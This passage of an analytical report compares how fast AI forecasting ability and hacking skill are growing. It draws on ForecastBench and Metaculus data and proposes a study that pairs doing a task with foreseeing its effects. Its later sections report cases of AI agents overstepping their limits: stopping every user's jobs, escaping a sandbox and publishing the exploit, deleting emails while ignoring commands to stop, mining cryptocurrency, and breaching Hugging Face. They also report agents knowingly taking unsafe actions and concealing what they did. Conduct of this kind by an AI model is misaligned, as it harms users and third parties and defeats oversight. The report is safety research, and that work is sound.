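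Because of the square root, a forecaster scored on a single question could get a better index on average by exaggerating. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds overlooked this in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* but later corrected the post. The incentive almost disappears in practice, because the institute takes the root only after averaging over hundreds of questions.

### The trend up to early 2026

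When the institute first compared models with people, in 2024, superforecasters were clearly ahead. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported that, if superforecasters and models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. By October 2025, the best models had passed the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year.

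*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reports an adjusted Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 improved on this with 0.102 in October 2025. Superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead, slightly more than the 0.015 that AI had gained in that year. A linear trend through the best scores reaches the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

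Part of the gain came from better elicitation. The institute ran its own models with basic prompts and no access to news, while xAI gave Grok web search and other tools and averaged eight forecasts. The trend follows the best setup known (see Section 6), so it reflects progress in both models and methods. The institute also keeps a baseline leaderboard for models without tools, but told Dominus that it plans to retire it.

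| Published | Best AI score | Superforecasters | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.101 | 0.081 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.102 | 0.085 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.103 | 0.086 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 67.9 | 70.6 | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

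The last two rows use the same forecasts on different scales, and their projected dates differ by two months. A trend that is straight in Brier scores curves upwards in the Brier Index, because the same fall in the Brier score adds more index points when the score is already low. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other. The change of scale matters less here than for tests A and B in Section 1, because the gap to the superforecasters was small and the line did not have to extend far.

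### The parity finding of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for current information, combines the forecasts of several models and has another model review the reasoning.

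If each AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi, 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for Google DeepMind. None of these probabilities is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it either, because a statistical test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

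The finding came earlier than the overall trend lines had predicted, but within their intervals. The finding and the predicted event differ slightly, because a system can be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters while still scoring slightly worse. The January projections for each type of question were more accurate. They gave June 2026 for dataset questions, where AI systems drew level in May, and August 2026 for market questions, where they drew level around the end of June.

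On a faster, preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July, but it covers only dataset questions, and early positions can change. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it in March, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

### A human baseline from 2024

The most detailed criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters. It has a commercial interest in the result, but most of its objections concern the study's design, which the institute has documented publicly.

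Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with one group of people at one moment. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part in July 2024. They rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives an average of about eight forecasters per question, while even a basic order from a client of the company involves 16 or more.

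The objection about teamwork is sound if the question is whether AI has matched the best people can do. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected in the other direction, pointing out that it compared one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That objection applies less to the 2026 systems, since Cassi's combines several models.

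The institute accepts that its extrapolation from the 2024 human baseline becomes less reliable over time. Even without that error, the baseline is imprecise. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Its width of 0.034 equals more than two years of progress by the best AI systems, which had been improving by 0.015 a year on those questions.

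The institute announced a fresh superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published the result by early December.

Metaculus provides a newer human baseline. Each season, it asks people and AI systems, which it calls bots, to forecast the same questions. Its Pro Forecasters are people with strong records on the platform. The table gives the score of a team of the best bots against a team of Pros. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

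| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Difference not significant (p = 0.94) |

Metaculus reported the results up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added those for the summer. The new human forecasts support the institute's conclusion that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about level. They also count against Good Judgment's remark that the Pros had led every quarterly competition by a large margin, which was true only up to mid-2025.

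The Metaculus series is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. The bots seem to have fallen further behind until mid-2025 and then closed almost the whole gap within a year, but the first four intervals overlap, so the early decline may be noise. The score also depends on which bots are on the team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about what the best ten bots scored in 2024. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

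Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, with other AI systems in second and fifth place. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in the answer.

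### Questions that reward data access

Good Judgment's second complaint is that many questions reward looking up data. Dataset questions cover subjects such as stock prices and temperatures, which have long records and clear base rates. A company would use a meteorological model, not a team of superforecasters, to predict next month's temperature. The sources of these questions are also public now, so AI developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters of 2024 could not. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that some of the superforecasters surveyed shared this concern, though as a group they expected AI to beat the benchmark earlier than other experts did.

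The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions. It gave weight to Cassi's lead on market questions because it considers them a better test of judgment. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. That may be true of individual questions, but it cannot explain the Metaculus results, because Metaculus staff write their own questions and the Pros no longer have a clear lead there either.

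The range of questions is a more lasting limit. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and those resolved so far are mostly short-term. The measured growth rate therefore describes forecasts of that kind. Good Judgment's clients more often want forecasts across a full range of outcomes, and its forecasters also help them decide what to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, lists AI progress as a weak subject for both human and AI forecasters, who have underestimated it every year.

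### Market prices in the prompt

On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the market's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. A model can repeat that price as its forecast. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

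Copying the market price distorts the growth rate of scores as well as their level. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when models received the price, and by more than twice as much, 0.036 a year, on the baseline leaderboard, where they did not. An early model that copies a good price already has a good score, which leaves later models less room to improve.

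Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems of 2026 still depend on prices in this way. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. But the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve decides on rates eight times a year.

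Dominus examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts to see which forecasters add information beyond the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price in their prompt. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, needed because some of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

A forecaster who copied the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone does not explain Cassi's result. Cassi does use prices, though. An earlier version of its system compared each forecast with the market and reconsidered when the two differed widely, which improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, or about seven months of progress at the overall rate. The superforecasters also saw the market prices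 in 2024, and some cited them in their explanations.

For comparison, the institute's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Most of a typical entry's score on market questions therefore comes from the market rather than its own skill.

### A scale that moves

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because harder questions joined the pool, which raised C, the average difficulty in the index formula, by 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077. The rise in C lowers every forecaster's index.

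Comparing published values from different months therefore gives the wrong growth rate. On market questions, the best AI entry had an index of 75.8 in April and Cassi's entry had 76.6 in August, a difference of 0.8 points. Reversing the formula with April's value of C gives the April entry an adjusted score of about +0.002. With August's C, that score gives an index of 71.8, so the gain on August's scale is 4.8 points.

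| Forecaster | Published in April | April score on August's scale | Published in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Best AI entry | 75.8 | 71.8 | 76.6 |

On a constant scale, the best AI entry gained 4.8 points in four months, six times the gain in the published figures. Some of this gain may be due to chance, since the intervals around individual entries are wide.

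Rescaling does not affect the parity claim, because it does not change the order of forecasters on any given date. To measure a trend, an analyst can take all the scores from one day's leaderboard or use the adjusted scores. The Brier scores published before March 2026 also drift. The superforecasters' score was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026, so a table that combines figures from different announcements, such as the one above, is reliable only within each row.

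### Predicting the consequences of one's own actions

Questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are about events that the forecaster does not influence, but an agent about to run a script has to predict what will happen if it runs the script and if it does not. The Brier score would work here too. If an agent gave a 5% chance that a script would delete important files, and it did, the agent's squared error would be 0.90. Testing successive models on such questions would produce a series like ForecastBench's.

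None of the tests described so far provides a series of foresight measurements over time. The study by Shayegani and colleagues in Section 1 measured whether agents went ahead with harmful tasks, not whether they expected the harm, and an agent can foresee damage and carry on anyway. A developer or research group may have a less well-known series, but the evidence here does not support any growth rate for foresight.

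The closest evidence comes from conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. An example is forecasting how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. By then the best systems were only about a year behind superforecasters on ordinary questions, so progress in forecasting events had not fully carried over to forecasting the effects of a choice. Experts interviewed by the blog expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

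An agent deciding what to do needs to know the causal effect of its choice, which even a good conditional forecast may not describe. If voters tend to remove a government when the economy is weak, a change of government will often come before a weak year without causing it.

The institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how much the decision changed the outcome. The same approach would suit computer agents, because a tester can restore a machine to a saved state and compare what happens with and without the agent's action. Results from a game may not carry over to software, though. Predicting what a script will do mostly requires reading code, so this kind of foresight might improve with coding skill even if forecasting world events does not.

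## Can cyber and coding trends be compared with foresight trends?

Some people argue that AI systems' destructive skill is outpacing their foresight and that accidents are therefore becoming more likely. The argument has five premises.

1. Researchers have measured how fast the relevant skills grow.
2. They have measured the growth of foresight in a unit that allows a comparison.
3. The difference between the two growth rates is stable, and not the product of one period or one test.
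4. Scores on tests of foresight reflect how well an agent understands the effects of its own actions.
5. The risk of accidents depends on the gap between skill and foresight.

### Do the skill measurements cover accidental damage?

The evidence for measured skill growth is good. Several groups using different tasks found that time horizons in both hacking and coding have doubled every three to six months since 2024. AISI's figure for hacking is 4.7 months.

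These figures measure how well a model completes an attack or programming job that a tester assigns. Accidents can require much less skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes one accident that required little skill and one that required hacking skill. In the first, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Any model with permission to stop jobs could have done this. In the second, a tester asked the model to escape from a restricted computer. It built a multi-step exploit to reach the internet and then, without being asked, posted details of the exploit on public websites.

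The cyber doubling time is therefore relevant to accidents like the second. The damage from accidents like the first depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do, and no doubling time exists for that.

### Converting forecasting scores into a growth rate

Forecasting scores can also be turned into a growth rate, but the result depends on how the analyst counts error. Bastani and colleagues reported that the best AI score on ForecastBench fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. Applying the doubling-time formula to this decline gives a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln(0.117/0.102), or about 61 months.

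According to the same post, superforecasters are 0.017 ahead of the best AI system, which implies a superforecaster score of 0.085. The AI systems' excess error, the part of their score above 0.085, fell from 0.032 to 0.017, a halving time of about 13 months.

| How the analyst counts error | October 2024 | October 2025 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the Brier score | 0.342 | 0.319 | 121 months |
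| Brier score | 0.117 | 0.102 | 61 months |
| Error above an assumed floor of 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 27 months |
| Error above the superforecasters' score | 0.032 | 0.017 | 13 months |

An analyst who compares the 61 months with AISI's 4.7 months would conclude that hacking skill grows 13 times as fast as foresight. Using the 13 months instead gives a factor of 2.8, even though the forecasts are the same.

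Growth rates based on excess error also become very sensitive to small differences as AI systems approach the human score. By July 2026, the remaining gap was too small for a statistical test to distinguish from zero. If it was 0.005, excess error had halved every 5 months since October 2025. If it was 0.002, the halving time was about 3 months, so foresight would appear to be growing faster than hacking skill. If the gap was exactly zero, the halving time can't be calculated.

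Converting the cyber trend into error rates doesn't solve the problem, because the halving time depends heavily on which tasks the analyst chooses. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 4.6 in a year. The error rate then halves about every 15 months on tasks that a model completes 20% of the time at the start of the year, and about every 6 months on tasks that it completes 90% of the time.

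Neither forecasting figure can be compared with the cyber figure of 4.7 months. The cyber figure measures growth in task length, which has no upper limit, while the forecasting figures measure a decline in error, which cannot fall below an unknown floor.

### Item response theory

Item response theory needs scores between 0 and 1. An analyst could rescale Brier scores to this range by setting 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, to 0 and the best achievable score to 1. If the best achievable Brier score is 0, the best AI system's rescaled score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the year to October 2025, a gain of 0.24 in log-odds. If it is 0.08, the rescaled score rose from 0.78 to 0.87, a gain of 0.63. The best achievable score is unknown, and this assumption alone changes the measured growth by a factor of 2.6.

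Even if an analyst knew the floor, foresight and hacking would still have no common unit, for the reason given in Section 2. The analyst could learn only whether forecasting skill is growing faster or more slowly than before.

### Why a forecast has no task length

METR's scale requires tasks that have an end point and take a skilled person a typical amount of time. A program repair is finished when the program works, but a forecast has no such end point. Someone asked for the probability of an election result can answer immediately or study the question for a month, and more work tends to improve the forecast gradually. Even after the election, a forecast of 70% is neither a success nor a failure.

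The time people choose to spend on a forecasting question is not a good substitute for task length. De Neufville writes that a language model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. Measured by his working time, this would be a week-long task, but the same question would be a ten-minute task for a forecaster who stops after ten minutes.

Lead time, the period between a forecast and the event, looks more promising because it has a true zero and forecasts usually get harder as it grows. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. The superforecasters' lead time is five times as long, or 2.3 doublings, which would take about 11 months at the cyber rate. However, this calculation treats days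 of waiting as equivalent to hours of work.

A forecast's lead time can be much longer than the work needed to make it, so it doesn't measure task length. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system took five minutes to make a 14-year forecast, estimating a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040.

Gains in lead time also aren't directly comparable across subjects. Suppose forecast error grows in proportion to lead time in one subject and to the square root of lead time in another. A forecaster who halves the error at every lead time can then forecast twice as far ahead with the same accuracy in the first subject (one doubling) and four times as far in the second (two doublings).

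Testing long lead times is also slow. A question about events 300 days away takes 300 days to resolve, and by then newer models have replaced the one that answered it. Astral Codex Ten notes that research concentrates on short-term forecasts for this reason, and lists long-term forecasting as an unsolved problem for AI.

Researchers could measure a time horizon for predicting the effects of one's own actions, though not for forecasting world events. For example, finding out what a script will do to a folder takes a skilled person a measurable amount of time, and the answer can be checked.

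### Which skill passed the human tiers first

Human tiers allow a comparison without a shared unit, because only the order of the dates matters.

| Human tier | Event forecasting | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | Passed during the year to October 2025 | Passed by March 2025 |
| Elite | Level with superforecasters by July 2026 | First place in a three-month contest in summer 2026 |

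AI systems reached the elite tier in hacking and event forecasting at about the same time. By this test, event forecasting was at elite level by mid-2026, so the comparison does not support the claim that foresight lags behind hacking. The dates don't show which skill passed the lower tier first.

It does not rule out the claim either. The tiers are not well matched, since the lower tier is members of the public in forecasting but teams that solved at least one challenge in hacking. Winning a contest is also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. De Neufville describes AI's recent successes in forecasting tournaments as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head competitions, and a first place in a hacking contest deserves the same caution. The forecasting result also relies on a human baseline from 2024.

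The comparison will be of little use for measuring growth after mid-2026, because there is no higher tier to compare a system against once it has passed the top one. ForecastBench can still measure progress beyond that point. The Forecasting Research Institute says the benchmark is not saturated and that AI systems may exceed superforecasters.

### Elicitation in the two fields

The cyber and forecasting trends also come from different kinds of testing. AISI measured its cyber doubling time with a fixed token budget, which holds back newer models more than older ones. The ForecastBench trend follows the best known setup, which improved over the period. The estimate of cyber growth is therefore probably too low, and the estimate of forecasting growth too high.

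The forecasting bias can be estimated roughly from Astral Codex Ten's report that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If the better setup accounted for six months of progress in the year to October 2025, it contributed 0.0075 Brier points, at a rate of 0.015 a year. Without it, the best score would have fallen only to 0.1095. The halving time would rise from 61 to about 126 months for raw error, and from 13 to about 31 months for excess error.

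The corrections in both fields make progress in hacking look faster relative to foresight, which supports the argument that skill is outpacing foresight. But the two rates have different units, so even perfectly matched testing would not show how large the difference is.

### Is the difference stable?

Some evidence suggests that each trend is steady. AI systems matched superforecasters on each type of question within about two months of the dates projected in January 2026, and when AISI left out any one model, its estimated doubling time for cyber changed little.

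However, both estimates changed within a few months by more than these results suggest. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, partly because the two estimates cover different periods. In forecasting, if the whole 0.017 gap closed between October 2025 and July 2026, the rate would be about 0.023 a year, 1.5 times the rate of the year before.

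The two trends also differ in shape, since time horizons grow exponentially while the forecasting projections assume that error falls linearly. If the best Brier score falls by 0.015 in each of two consecutive years, its halving time drops from 61 to 52 months. The difference between the two rates would therefore narrow even if both trends continued unchanged.

Both trends can be measured together only over a short period. AISI's cyber estimate covers late 2024 to February 2026, and later models did too well on its longest tasks for their time horizons to be estimated reliably. Both growth rates also changed during or soon after those 15 months, so a difference between them over that period is weak evidence of a lasting one.

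### From forecasting events to foreseeing one's own effects

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a model that forecasts elections accurately may also reason better about what a script will do. This is the best reason to treat ForecastBench as a measure of the foresight needed to avoid accidents, but the evidence is indirect.

A general score can hide slower progress in particular abilities. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 language models and three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions. Models tended to lag behind people in self-awareness and in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some functions in these areas did not rise along with the models' overall scores. The benchmark does not test whether models can predict the effects of their actions.

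*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested whether seven models, given recordings of agents using office software and acting in simulated households, could predict if an action would break a safety rule. The action was either the agent's next one or a later one, up to the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks.

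The models were often right overall but missed many of the risky actions, and several missed far more when the action was further ahead. Part of this increase may come from having to guess what the agent would do in the meantime, rather than from poor understanding of consequences. The study compares models at one point in time, so it provides no growth rate.

A model can have high accuracy and still miss risks because most actions are harmless. If 5 out of 100 actions are risky, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones.

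The Brier score has a similar weakness, because small differences in score can correspond to large differences in the ability to foresee rare accidents. Suppose one script in 100 deletes something important. An agent that gives every script a 1% chance of doing so will have a Brier score of about 0.0099, which looks excellent, although the agent cannot tell a dangerous script from a safe one. A much better agent, which gives the dangerous scripts a 90% chance and the safe ones 0.1%, will score about 0.0001. The two scores differ by less than 0.01, which is smaller than superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the best AI system in October 2025.

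### Does accident risk depend on the gap?

A simple model shows why the gap could matter. Let c be the share of harmful actions that an agent can carry out, and f the share of harms that it foresees and avoids. If c and f are independent, the agent causes unforeseen harm in c × (1 − f) of the cases where harm is possible.

Suppose an early agent can carry out 40% of the harmful actions and foresees 50% of the harms. It causes harm in 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of cases. A later agent can carry out 80% and foresees 75%, so it causes harm in 0.8 × 0.25, also 20%. Skill doubled and foresight rose by only half, but the risk stayed the same because the share of missed harms halved. Risk depends on skill multiplied by the share of harms missed, so comparing the growth rates of skill and foresight does not show whether risk is rising.

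The model also assumes that an agent avoids the harms it foresees, but there is evidence against this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several benchmarks found agents recognising unsafe actions and carrying them out anyway. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found signs that it represented them as rule violations or security risks. Anthropic found the same awareness in Mythos 5, released in June 2026. An AI model can recognise that an action is forbidden without predicting the damage it will cause, so these findings don't show that the models foresaw the consequences. But they suggest that more foresight would not have prevented all of the incidents.

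Zhao and colleagues tested how predictions affect agents. In one experiment, a second copy of Qwen3.5-27B predicted the consequences of each action before the agent carried it out. If the predicted consequences were bad enough, the system blocked the action and asked the agent for another. They then replaced the predictions with other kinds of feedback. The table shows how well the agent followed the rules on office tasks and how much of the work it completed, both scored from 0 to 100.

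| Feedback before each action | Keeping to the rules | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's own prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The prediction, reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of the action in a separate copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Giving the agent the actual result of an action made it no safer than giving it the model's own prediction. The agent followed the rules better when given irrelevant text or reversed predictions than when given real predictions, probably because it completed less work and so had fewer opportunities to break a rule. These results are for Qwen3.5-27B, one of three models tested in this experiment.

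The effect of real predictions also varied between models. With the same kind of check, all four agents in the study followed the rules better on office tasks, but on household tasks the share confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for three. The check used about six times as many tokens on office tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better prediction helps only if agents act on it.

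Anthropic offers another reason why risk may not follow the gap. It calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but says the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but puts clients in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder, more remote climbs. The comparison suggests that risk can rise even if foresight keeps up with skill, because people give a more capable agent more dangerous work.

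*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that if designers score an agent by its outcomes, and the score leaves out something people care about, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capabilities. On this view, improving foresight might increase the danger, because an agent that predicts consequences better can pursue a bad goal more effectively. Objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do, do not have this problem.

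Developers can also reduce risk without improving foresight. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that gains in capability and safety appear only partly correlated. Training aimed directly at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability far more than general capability gains would predict.

The gap between skill and foresight therefore matters for accidents in which an agent does harm it neither intends nor expects. The agents that ran a script without reading it in the study by Shayegani and colleagues may be an example. For accidents in which an agent knowingly takes a forbidden action, its willingness to break rules matters more.

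### What incident counts can show

Past accidents are another possible argument that skill has outpaced foresight. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described three incidents from the previous three weeks and concluded that they formed a pattern. One AI agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her commands to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

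Three events are too few to establish a trend. If incidents became public at a constant average rate of one a week, the chance of at least one in each of three consecutive weeks would be about one in four. Three reports in three weeks are consistent with any true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 a week.

More reports alone would not solve the problem, because the number of public incidents depends on how much people use agents and how many incidents become known. The numbers in the table are invented.

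| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1 million | 5 million |
| Serious incidents per million sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Serious incidents | 20 | 50 |
| Share that become public | 10% | 30% |
| Public incidents | 2 | 15 |

Public incidents rise to 7.5 times their earlier number, even though agents cause half as many serious incidents per session. Disclosure can change for reasons unrelated to agents' behavior, such as new laws or more press attention. Fortune notes that no law required disclosure of the cryptocurrency incident.

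Agents' permissions also change. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview greater access than earlier models and supervised it less often, because the model was more reliable. Each mistake could therefore do more damage, even if mistakes became rarer.

The same questions apply to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skill. The breach shows that AI agents can attack a real company, which tests on simulated networks could not establish. By itself, it does not show whether the agents failed to foresee the harm or foresaw it and went ahead. Running more hacking tests would also create more opportunities for a breach. An attack on an outside company is also more likely to become public than an agent's mistake inside the company that runs it.

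Incidents can still change how developers judge risk. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations. Such reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, but not how fast it is growing.

Incident counts are more useful if a developer also records the number of sessions and keeps permissions and monitoring the same for each model. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of early versions of Mythos Preview, it found that the models clearly concealed their actions in fewer than one in a million sessions. Rates this low are hard to compare. For example, if two equally risky models each ran 10 million sessions and caused 30 incidents in total, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten.

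### A paired study of doing and foreseeing

A more direct test would give the same agents the same tasks and record both whether they complete each task and how well they predict what their actions will change. *UndoBench* (2026) used a similar design to study recovery from faults, testing agents in 2,880 paired trials, with and without an injected fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without a fault, and they recovered from the fault in 46.7% of the trials they had completed without one. Changing the recovery method raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5% without changing how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, which shows that the two abilities can change separately.

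For foresight, testers could use the saved-state comparison from Section 7, running the same computer with and without the agent's action. Differences such as deleted files, stopped jobs or sent messages would show what the action caused.

Before the action, the agent would estimate the probability of each possible effect. The questions should include effects that do not happen, so that an agent can't score well by always predicting damage. Testers should also report the share of harmful effects that the agent missed, because an agent can miss some and still get a good Brier score.

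Asking an agent for a prediction could change what it does. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents doing office tasks changed their planned action in 88% to 95% of cases after consulting a prediction. Testers could avoid this by copying the session just before the action and asking for the prediction only in the copy.

The agent would need the same token budget for acting and predicting. Testers would also have to rerun older models with the newest tools, so that better testing in one half of the study does not look like faster growth.

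Skilled people would then do the same tasks and predict the same effects, while testers timed and scored both. This would give both abilities a time horizon in hours of work by the same people, which removes one source of error in comparisons between fields. The horizons would be meaningful only if the time people need predicts AI success at both doing the tasks and predicting their effects. Even then, an extra hour might not mean the same increase in difficulty for doing a task as for predicting its effects.

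The researchers should fix the scale before they see any results. For example, they could count a prediction as successful if the agent assigns a probability of at least 80% to every harmful effect and at most 20% to every effect that does not occur. Changing these limits later would change the foresight horizon and possibly the growth rate. For the same reason, the researchers should also choose the models, the period and the rule for cheating in advance.

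The study would have to be large to tell the two growth rates apart. METR's time horizon estimates are often uncertain by one doubling in either direction, and comparing two growth rates requires four horizons, two for each ability. If their errors were independent, the difference in growth would be uncertain by about two doublings either way. A skill whose horizon doubles every 4.7 months gains 5.1 doublings in 24 months. The study could detect slower growth in foresight only if foresight gained fewer than 3.1 doublings in that time, which means a doubling time longer than 7.7 months. Using the same tasks and people for both abilities should reduce this uncertainty, because some errors would affect both equally.

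Researchers should report that one ability grew faster only if the result holds on every reasonable scale. If the result reverses between log-odds and error rates, as with tests A and B in Section 1, they should publish the scores without saying which ability grew faster.

The study could also measure the share of trials in which an agent carries out a harmful action without having predicted the harm, which requires no common scale. If this share rises between model generations on the same tasks, unforeseen accidents are becoming more common on those tasks, whichever ability grew faster. If harmful actions become more common mainly because agents predict the harm and act anyway, better foresight would not be enough to prevent them.
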